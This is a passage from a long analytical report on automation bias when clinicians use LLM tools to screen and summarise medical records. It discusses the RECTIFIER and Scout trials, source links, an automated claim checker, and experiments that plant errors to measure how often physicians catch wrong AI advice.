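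Higher enrolment doesn't measure how many eligible patients RECTIFIER missed. The AI arm would have had the same 35 enrolments whether the tool had wrongly rejected ten other people or 200. If recall was the same as in the 2024 test and staff approved the right patients, RECTIFIER missed about 38 eligible patients in addition to the 458 found. But recall could easily have been different in this group, where far fewer patients qualified.

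The results suggest that AI screening left fewer eligible patients unfound than manual screening did. Random assignment should have given both arms similar numbers of eligible people, and screening found 174 more in the AI arm. If most of those 174 really qualified, this is a good reason to use the tool. However, a rejection by the AI may be final, whereas staff can still find patients who are waiting for manual review.

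The researchers also compared the race, gender and ethnicity of the people enrolled in each arm and found no significant differences. With 54 people, they could have detected only very large differences. The comparison also leaves out everyone the AI rejected. Unlu and colleagues had recommended a more useful check in their 2024 paper, comparing the social circumstances of the patients screened in and screened out.

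They also recommended that a clinician review patients before enrolment. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* explains that in most trials, this final check covers patients staff have judged eligible, so it does not include those the AI has already ruled out.

### Checking a random sample of rejected records

A hospital can estimate how many eligible patients it is missing by having people review a random sample of the records the AI rejected. Suppose the AI rejects 1,800 patients, about as many as were not found eligible in the AI arm, and reviewers find no eligible patients in a random sample of 300.

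This does not prove that the AI missed nobody. If a share *p* of the rejected patients is eligible, the probability of finding none in the sample is about (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected patients, or about 18 people, are eligible. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so with 100 records instead of 300 it would be about 3%, or 53 people.

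Whether 18 missed patients is acceptable depends on how many the AI found. Recall is at least 96% if it found 458, but could be as low as 53% if it found only 20. The hospital would then need a much larger sample to rule out recall that low.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. In the 2024 test, staff missed about 10% of eligible patients, and that miss rate would raise the limit from 18 to about 20. They also wrongly accepted 16% of ineligible patients, so they would mark nearly 50 of the 300 rejected patients as eligible even if none were. A clinician would therefore have to confirm every apparent miss.

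Automation bias could affect this check too, because reviewers who know that the AI rejected every chart they review may simply agree with it. Hiding the AI's decisions and mixing in some charts it accepted would make the review more independent.

The main drawback is the work involved. Reviewing 300 charts would take 185 hours at 37 minutes each, the time coordinators took per chart in the oncology trial. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) gives a cost of $0.11 per patient for RECTIFIER, compared with an estimated $34.75 for traditional screening in large, late-stage trials. At those prices, reviewing the sample would cost about $10,400, and running the AI on the whole arm would cost about $250. The sample would still cost far less than screening everyone by hand, and a hospital would not need to repeat the check for every search unless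 the model, the questions or the way staff write notes changed.

Neither account of the RECTIFIER trial mentions such a sample, and it is unclear whether any clinical study has used one. *Translating evidence into practice*, a small study, went further and compared an adapted version of TrialGPT with expert answers for all 149 patients, including those the tool had rejected. The tool missed two of the 11 eligible patients.

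Those two patients were 1.5% of the 137 TrialGPT rejected, but 18% of those who qualified. A random sample of 50 rejected charts would have missed both about 40% of the time. The researchers also tested manual screening on 55 of the patients, including all 11 eligible ones, and it found only four of the 11. A hospital that checks a sample of the AI's rejections would therefore have good reason to check a sample of its staff's rejections too.

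## Source links as a safeguard in Duke's record-search trial

A hospital can check a random sample of answers to learn how often an AI tool is wrong, but a clinician asking about one patient needs to know whether that particular answer is right. Many question-answering tools therefore provide source links from statements in an answer to the passages in the record that should support them. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, built its tool Scout around such links. In a randomised trial, Scout saved staff time without lowering the quality of their work, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone used the links. Almost all the evidence in this section concerns single charts.

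### How Scout links an answer to the record

A user selects a patient and types a question or pastes in a form to complete. An LLM called the orchestrator plans the search and gives parts of it to sub-agents, which look for laboratory results, medicines or relevant passages in notes. If a doctor asks how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can look up when the patient was on the drug and then fetch the results from that period.

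Each sub-agent passes on the identifier of every item it uses, and Scout attaches these identifiers to the claims in its answer. The user can open an "evidence card" that shows the original data or, for a note, the passage that Scout drew on. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues argue that tying each claim to a source makes answers easier to verify and reduces errors.

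A link to a real passage does not guarantee that the passage supports the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to back up clinical answers with word-for-word quotations and found that the quotations often failed to support every detail. They used reference material instead of patient records, but an evidence card could have the same weakness, such as confirming a drug's name but not its dose.

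### Faster work of similar quality

Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a task based on real work in their field and chose 10 patients whose charts they knew. In oncology, participants summarised a patient's history for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss treatment. In psychiatry, they assessed whether a patient's depression had resisted treatment. In emergency medicine, they looked for a more specific diagnosis than "chest pain".

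The 20 participants were seven senior doctors, three trainees, three nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and seven other staff, such as transplant coordinators. Each completed 10 cases in random order, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Everyone in a specialty reviewed the same patients, so the analysis could allow for some charts being harder than others.

Participants timed themselves, and their times with Scout included typing the request and waiting for the answer. They were told to verify their work in Scout or the record and to stop timing once they felt comfortable passing it on. The physician who had written the task then scored each result from 0 to 10, without knowing who had produced it or whether they had used Scout.

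| | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% shorter (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| Workload, 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 32.81 | 24.07 | −8.74 (−12.02 to −5.46) |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10 | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to +0.61) |
| Completeness, 0 to 10 | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (+0.44 to +1.24) |
| Relevance, 0 to 10 | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to +0.43) |

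Gao and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point in quality. All three confidence intervals were above −0.5, so Scout met this standard on every measure, and completeness clearly improved.

However, average scores can hide rare but serious mistakes. On the accuracy scale, 8 means no clinically significant errors, while 6 can mean one error that might affect treatment, such as a wrong allergy. If Scout had caused such an error in one task out of ten, lowering those scores from 8 to 6, the average would have fallen by only 0.2 points, well within the margin.

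Most specialties had only two participants, so the trial cannot show in which specialties Scout works best. The team that ran the trial also built Scout, although blind grading gives some protection against favouritism.

### Participants felt they had done slightly worse

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. With Scout, participants reported much less effort and mental demand, less time pressure, and about the same frustration. They rated their own performance 4.8 points worse on a 100-point scale, even though the graders scored their work at least as highly as without Scout.

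Gao and colleagues suggest several reasons. People who find information themselves become familiar with the chart, which may make them more confident in the result. When participants used Scout, they had to rely on a system whose reasoning they could not fully see, and they may have felt less ownership of the answer. They had also received only brief training and may have been unsure how to verify Scout's output. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

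Participants may also have known that they had not checked everything. That would be reasonable, and a little doubt could protect against automation bias if it led people to open more sources. Gao and colleagues could compare each participant's self-rating with the number of evidence cards they opened, if Scout's logs include those clicks.

The drop in mental demand is similarly hard to interpret. Scout did much of the searching, which should make the work easier. But low mental demand can also reflect less checking, as it may have in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

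### What the trial cannot show about automation bias

The trial did not measure how many of Scout's errors participants kept. The researchers planted no errors in Scout's answers, and the graders did not score its unedited answers on the same scale. The accuracy score of 8.28 could therefore mean that participants corrected many mistakes or that they copied answers that were already good.

The trial's outcomes also did not include whether participants opened the source links, but the timings suggest that they cannot have checked every claim thoroughly. Five of Scout's answers that the team later examined by hand contained 187 claims, or about 37 per answer. An average task took 6.03 minutes, which leaves just under 10 seconds per claim, including typing the request, waiting for the answer and filling in the form. Those five answers may have been unusually long, but even with half as many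 claims, a participant would have had less than 20 seconds for each.

Selective checking may be sensible. A transplant coordinator who knows that a wrong dialysis date would cause trouble can check the date and skip the rest. The trial does not show whether participants checked the right items.

Another weakness in the grading is that one physician per specialty wrote the task, picked the charts and scored the results. Nobody measured whether a second grader would have agreed. Knowing a patient's chart helps a physician notice mistakes, but they could still overlook an error in a part they did not remember.

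The trial did not show how staff would use Scout when nobody was grading them. Between September and December 2025, 213 people at Duke used it in a pilot and asked 6,641 questions. More than half of the questions asked for a broad summary or chart review, and such answers contain the most claims to check. Users rated only 4.2% of the answers, and 62.5% of those ratings were positive. Gao and colleagues do not report how often users opened an evidence card.

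### How clinicians use links to single sentences

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested another tool's interface in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. Every sentence of the AI summary is a link, and clicking it opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. With an ordinary citation, the reader may have to search through several pages of the cited note.

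Forty-six medical students, residents and senior doctors tried the tool in half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024. They reviewed summaries of two invented patients, one with an ankle injury and one with several years of visits to different specialists. They talked through what they were doing and chose which sentences to inspect.

Participants liked the tool, giving it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Many said they wanted to check only certain statements, mainly those that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision. Parambath and colleagues recorded the sessions but do not report how many sentences participants opened, or which ones.

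The three researchers also did not measure how long checks took or how many errors people caught, and they acknowledge that the study cannot show whether the links help clinicians find mistakes. They had refined the summaries with clinicians' feedback beforehand, so there may have been few mistakes to find. All three have a financial stake in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface.

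The participants' stated strategy would catch some errors better than others. A false report of a heart transplant would surprise almost any doctor and prompt a click on the source link. A blood pressure drug that the patient stopped taking last year would look ordinary in a summary, so a doctor who checks only surprising statements would probably not check it.

The tool's linking method is another possible source of error. It links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the original note and classes the summary sentence as "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70. Two very similar sentences can still disagree about a dose or a date. Clinicians helped choose the threshold, but the researchers did not formally validate it.

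### How often people go back to the record

The best available figure on how often clinicians consult the record is self-reported. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues asked eight physicians at Mass General Brigham to answer 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. For half of the patients, the physicians had an AI summary as well as the record. The summary listed the type and date of its source notes but did not link to them.

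The physicians stated where they had found the information for each answer, and they had to name the record even if they had used it only to verify the summary. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. Of these answers, 88.0% were correct, compared with 86.4% of answers based only on the record, a difference that could be due to chance. Relying on the summary did no visible harm, but the researchers had not planted errors, so the result does not show what would have happened with a worse summary.

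The physicians relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of the questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that readers can easily confirm a fact that appears in a summary, but are less willing to assume that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record.

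This is encouraging because it suggests that clinicians know a summary can leave things out. However, the questionnaire specifically asked about reasons not to prescribe the drug, and a busy doctor who reads a summary without that prompt may not think to look for them.

Reports from larger deployments contain even less information about checking. At Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels, 1,028 people used an LLM assistant over five months in 2025. Each answer lists the documents the assistant consulted, and users can open them inside the record system, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025). The paper gives the number of conversations but not how often users opened a document.

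Stanford's ChatEHR has a much larger user base. It loads a patient's records into an LLM and answers questions in a chat window. The hospital opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025, after a training video that stressed verifying its answers. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 people had completed the training and held more than 23,000 sessions in about three months. By July 2026, ChatEHR had over 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to its developers at the Shah Lab.

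Stanford University (2025) said in June that ChatEHR's citations to the record were still in development. Shah and colleagues later listed citations among the features some users had expected. Without links, a user has to find the relevant note in the record system, and a log of clicks in the chat window would not show whether they did.

About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consisted of one question and one answer. The user may then have read the notes or accepted the answer without checking. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and in the Brussels pilot, doctors rated 5.8% of the answers. One doctor gave a positive rating while complaining that the assistant had failed to copy the details of an eye operation. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people checked.

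ChatEHR also screens groups of patients automatically, which provides some evidence on patient lists. One tool suggests patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and another suggests surgical patients who may need extra medical support. Clinicians agreed with 81% and 77.9%, respectively, of the suggestions on which they gave feedback, so they were willing to disagree. But these figures don't measure how many wrong suggestions clinicians accepted, and they leave out patients the tools never suggested.

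### A link can expose a false statement but not a missing fact

A source link works best when the AI has stated something the record does not support. If an answer says a patient is allergic to penicillin but the linked note says the patient's sister has the allergy, anyone who opens the note can see the mistake in seconds. In the Brussels pilot, a doctor reported that the assistant had mentioned palliative care plans that appeared nowhere in the notes. The plans were real, but a search for the source would have shown that nobody had written them down.

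If an answer leaves out a fact, there is no link for the reader to check. If Scout lists only two of a patient's three allergies, both links can lead to the right passages, and the reader can confirm both allergies without learning about the third.

Omissions seem to be common. Doctors in Brussels selected a reason for 16 negative ratings, citing an omission in six and a hallucination in one. In a Stanford pilot, doctors found omissions in 25 of 100 AI-written hospital summaries and hallucinations in two, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*.

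The Brussels assistant's source list is also an incomplete safeguard. For each question, the assistant selects up to 20 of the hospital's own documents and stops adding text at 50,000 characters. Users can see which documents it used, but the list omits any relevant letter that did not fit. One doctor noticed that the assistant seemed to read imaging reports but not pathology reports, but that gap affected many patients, so it was easier to spot than one missing letter in one chart.

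A link can also make a wrong answer look right. Gao and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that one of Scout's main types of error was citing old information that a newer note contradicted. For example, a card may show a March note that lists a drug, when a June note records that the patient has stopped taking it. A careful reader who opens the card will see that the source supports Scout's answer and may become more confident in the error.

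Errors in ChatEHR's summaries would vary in the same way. Errors during the pilot mostly involved the order of events, mixed-up numbers, who had done what, and wrong inferences about the care plan. A reader can check a laboratory value against one passage, but to check the order of events, they may need to read several notes, including some the answer does not cite.

The forms in Duke's trial made some omissions easier to notice. A transplant coordinator had to enter the date of the last stress test, so a missing date left an obvious gap. This may have contributed to the good completeness scores. Omissions are harder to notice in a list of earlier cancer treatments, which can look complete with one missing, or in a general summary, which has no fields to leave blank.

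### A second model that checks the first

Because people cannot check every claim, Duke also tested an automated checker. It adapts a method from *VeriFact*, in which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared statements in clinical text with the patient's record. The checker uses GPT-4.1 to split an answer into claims and compare each one with the passages Scout cited. If those passages do not support a claim, the checker searches the full text of the relevant documents. It then labels unsupported claims as hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, or inaccuracies, which contradict it.

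The checker flagged 51 errors in 70 answers, 27 of them hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. It found no errors in 47 of the answers. The team then checked all 187 claims for five patients by hand.

| Checker's verdict | Claims | Result of the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All supported |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported, 6 not adequately supported |

Nearly two-thirds of the flags were therefore false alarms. In several cases, Scout had cited the right evidence but the checker failed to recognise it. In others, the checker flagged a reasonable paraphrase or the absence of information that the question did not require. In one explanation, it wrote both that the chart did not fully support the claim that a patient had lost teeth and that the problem list confirmed it.

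Of the six remaining claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four, about 2% of all claims in the sample, were wrong.

The five patients may not be typical. They accounted for 17 of the 51 flags, or 3.4 per answer, while the other 65 answers averaged about 0.5. The false alarm rate could be quite different in those 65 answers.

No errors were found among the 170 claims the checker passed, but the error rate for passed claims could still be as high as about 1.7%, the 95% upper limit given by the same calculation as for a sample of rejected charts. At 37 claims per answer, that rate would mean roughly two missed errors in every three answers. Claims about the same patient are also likely to share problems, so the true uncertainty is larger.

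Automation bias could have affected the hand check if the reviewers knew the checker's verdicts and tended to agree with them. Gao and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers knew the verdicts. In *VeriFact*, clinicians judged one claim at a time using the patient's notes. They did not see the text the claim came from or know whether a person or an LLM had written that text.

Duke's results also suggest that Stanford's error rate may be too high. Shah and colleagues used a similar checker, whose prompts Duke copied, to estimate that ChatEHR made 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. If only six in 17 of Stanford's flags were correct, as at Duke, the true figure would be about 0.8. The two hospitals' tools and records differ, so this is only a rough indication of the effect of false alarms.

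### What false alarms would do to a reviewer's attention

Duke uses its checker to monitor Scout's quality over time, so false alarms mainly create some work for the monitoring team. They would matter more if clinicians saw the flags beside each answer.

Such flags could save a lot of effort at first. In the hand-checked sample, a reviewer who looked up only the 17 flagged claims would have found all six known problems without reading the sources for the other 170. But in about two out of three checks, the reviewer would have found nothing wrong. After a few weeks, a busy doctor might reasonably start dismissing flags, including correct ones, without opening the record.

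Some doctors might instead believe a false alarm and delete a true statement, just as students in the prescribing experiment dropped safe medicines. Duke's sample contained 11 false alarms, each of which could have led a doctor to delete correct information.

A doctor could also take the absence of a flag as proof that somebody had already checked the claim, as with the missing alerts in the prescribing experiment. This would be risky if Scout and its checker made the same mistakes, which is plausible because both use OpenAI models.

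Making the checker less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but might let more errors through. Even a perfect checker would share the main weakness of source links, because it checks only the claims in the answer and would miss an allergy that Scout left out.

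## Whether clinicians catch planted AI errors, and whether training or forced checks help

The trial of Scout could not show how many of the tool's mistakes staff passed on, because nobody knew in advance where the mistakes were. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in AI output and measuring how often reviewers catch them. Several teams have done this with doctors, but they showed them one message, case or image at a time, so none of the results below comes from a patient list.

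### Why researchers plant errors

Average accuracy is a poor measure of automation bias because a tool's help and harm can cancel out, as with the oncology trial's totals. When researchers plant an error, they know the right answer and who saw the wrong one, so they can count how many of those people kept the wrong answer.

The number of errors people miss with AI needs to be compared with the number missed by people working without it. Many experiments compare wrong AI advice only with correct advice, so their results combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful help. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed the dangerous medicine far more often with wrong alerts than with correct ones, but more than half of that difference came from losing the help of correct alerts.

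Researchers also choose how hard the planted errors are to spot. More people will miss a subtle error than an obvious one, so catch rates from different experiments are not comparable.

### Most physicians sent replies with errors in them

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

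At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the error in the reply about the child. One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that used edits to judge whether physicians were reading AI drafts would have classed those four as careful reviewers.

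Of the same physicians, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 said the tool reduced their mental workload and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since only one physician caught every error, at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a reply with a serious error. User ratings were also weak evidence of accuracy in the Nottingham beta test, but in this study the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

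Medical Economics mentions no comparison group that wrote replies without AI, so the physicians' failures to catch errors in the simulation may be only partly due to automation bias. A physician could give outdated vaccination advice without AI, but it seems less likely that 15 out of 20 would have missed a child's textbook signs of ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. The researchers suggest several causes, including burnout and the tendency to stop looking for alternatives after seeing a plausible answer. They also note that most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the physicians less watchful.

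Doctors in real clinics may be more careful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the paper presents as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the AI's text. But the trial did not plant errors in the assessments. If the assessments were mostly right, doctors who relied on them heavily could have written much the same notes as doctors who never saw them.

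### Trained physicians still followed wrong advice

One possible remedy for automation bias is to teach doctors how LLMs fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

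| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The journal *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, according to Sánchez. The figures in the table are from the preprint and may differ slightly from the final ones.

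These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group came with good advice. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the unadjusted 11.6-point gap in the reasoning score would be about 23 points on those cases. Consulting the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap is due to help the second group did not get.

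The trial can't show whether training helps, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, which would make the course a great success, or the same 14 as the trained ones. To find out, researchers would have to randomise physicians to take the course or not, and then randomise each group to correct or altered advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to errors in AI advice, so a hospital should not treat a training video as its main safeguard.

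Training may still be worthwhile for other reasons. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from LLM support when they have also had AI training. That benefit applies when the advice is good, and is separate from the ability to catch bad advice.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from automation bias more clearly than knowledge of AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, compared residents at two levels of radiology training. Those at the higher level had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

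### The mammogram experiment

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, also involved breast imaging. As Sánchez describes the design, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each one. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

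| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but little difference when they were right. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

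Sánchez regards these figures as proof that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but as a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a screening product would make. The high error rate is less of an objection for record search, where staff may well face similar rates. In the Nottingham evaluation, an average of 29% of the patients on a list did not belong there, and the oncology tool got more than a third of its answers wrong in the interim analysis.

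Other measurements are lower. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology experiment, reported automation bias "in its purest form", meaning errors that people were unlikely to make without the AI, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure made these errors more severe but not more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect a change in frequency. Much of the difference from the mammogram figures may come from the definition, since those figures count every wrong rating and the 7% counts only errors that the AI appears to have caused.

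*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), provides a cleaner comparison because its 259 American clinicians also worked without AI. They decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions based on real records. On the kind of question the AI got wrong, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong prediction. They all did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. But around 12 points is probably closer to the effect of wrong advice than the 60 points in the mammogram experiment, which had no such baseline.

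Doctors also defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount. If a practice replaces an AI-generated patient list with one from a trusted analyst, staff may therefore check it no more closely.

### Warnings, confidence ratings and withheld answers

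The simplest safeguard is a warning that the AI can be wrong. In the prescribing experiment, every participant received such a warning and an instruction to double-check, but the wrong alerts still misled most of them. As with the training course, the warning was not enough, but it may still have helped. The experiment could not measure its effect because there was no group without it.

A confidence rating can show a busy reader which answers need checking, whereas a general warning applies equally to every answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial of trained physicians, tested such a rating in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's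 accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families.

Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result for any safeguard here, since the display is easy to add and leaves the decision to the physician. However, the study is a preprint, and the confidence interval is wide. The two parts of the display always appeared together, so either could have caused the improvement, and the abstract does not report whether the physicians took longer.

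I expect the traffic light to work less well on an AI's own mistakes. Other LLMs have a fair chance of recognising a deliberate error, but they may share the misunderstanding that led to a natural one.

In record search, the rating models would also need the right notes. If the retrieval step missed a letter and all three models receive only the passages that the first model used, they will probably all give the answer a green light.

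A tool can also withhold its doubtful answers. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by showing some clinicians the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. Accuracy recovered only partly, and clinicians failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their own practice. They seem to have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though each had to tick a box before continuing to confirm that the model might or might not have predicted the condition.

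This safeguard also had an unrealistic advantage in the experiment, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it would miss some.

The same problem arises when a chart-screening tool labels a criterion "unclear". If staff treat "unclear" as "not met", an eligible patient drops out of the search without anyone deciding to exclude them. A hospital could avoid this by having a person review every "unclear" chart, but staff would then have more charts to read.

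### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt people before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait or commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ways of explaining the AI's advice. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, and they helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

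According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the forcing designs that helped people resist wrong predictions also made them follow correct ones less often, so overall they did no better than people without AI.

Results from medicine are even less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on judging the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. Lack of time is the other obstacle, as the title *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) suggests in a study of how ophthalmologists view such designs.

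Time matters even more in record search, because answering first means reading the chart first. A coordinator who had to judge all 13 criteria before seeing the AI's answers would spend the full 37 minutes or so on each patient, plus the time needed to compare answers. Answering first makes more sense for one or two criteria on which the tool is known to be weak. In the oncology trial, coordinators could have recorded their own rating of performance status before seeing the AI's, and used its biomarker answers straight away.

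### Forcing people to open the source

A record-search tool could require users to open the passage behind an answer before accepting it, but this would not ensure that they compare the two. None of these experiments tested that rule, though some results are relevant. Nearly half of the students who looked up the medicine behind a false alarm still dropped it, and at least four physicians edited each faulty draft without removing the error.

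At 20 seconds per claim, checking all of the roughly 37 claims in one of Scout's hand-checked answers would take more than 12 minutes, longer than the average task took without Scout. People would soon learn to click through the checks as fast as the software allowed. A rule that covers only allergies, current medicines and the facts that decide eligibility would be more bearable, and staff might take it more seriously.

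Making AI answers easier to check probably helps more than making checks compulsory. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to a 12-page discharge summary may not meet that condition unless it opens at the right sentence.

### How far the results apply to record search

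Diagnosis and image reading often depend on judgement, and a doctor who disagrees with the AI may have no way to prove it wrong. But many questions about a medical record have a written answer, so reviewers who look for it have an advantage over the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

The drafted replies suggest that clinicians often won't catch AI errors. Fifteen of the 20 physicians let the error through, even though the signs of ketoacidosis were presumably in the message they were answering. In a record search, clinicians may have to look for the evidence against the AI's answer, which could be in a letter from three years ago.

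In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, an AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because control of the disease was getting worse. The record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Worsening control is the usual reason for such a change, so someone reading only the summary would have had no cause to doubt it. The clinician rating the summary found the error by checking the full record, a step that the study required but that is optional in a busy clinic.

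The planted errors in all of these experiments were unrelated to one another, so catching one did not help with the next. Errors in a patient list can share a cause, which helps the reviewer. One wrong code can misclassify hundreds of patients, and a reviewer who asks why a single patient is on the list may uncover the whole mistake. A catch rate of one in three would be alarming for separate drug errors, but it could be enough to expose a bad query if the reviewer opens several charts.

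Checking the search results would not reveal patients the search left out. The closest evidence is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The readers also had the missed cancers on screen, whereas someone reviewing a patient list never sees the patients left out.

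A simple version of answering first might help here. Before running a search, a pharmacist or practice manager could write down a few patients who should be on the list, then check that they are. If a search finds 74% of the right patients, the average in Nottingham, the probability that it finds all of five named patients is 0.74^5, or about 22%, so the check would expose a gap nearly four times out of five. It would do so less often if the patients staff remember also tend to have the most complete records, and an analyst who knows none of the patients by name couldn't use it.

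## False entries from AI summaries in a London practice and in hospital pilots

Experiments with planted errors put no patient at risk when a reviewer misses one. In 2025, a general practice in London saved a false AI summary to a patient's medical record, and the patient found the similar error himself. The staff involved, like those in later hospital pilots, were reviewing one patient's document at a time, but a false entry in one record can also affect every patient list that draws on it.

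### A diabetes diagnosis for a man without diabetes

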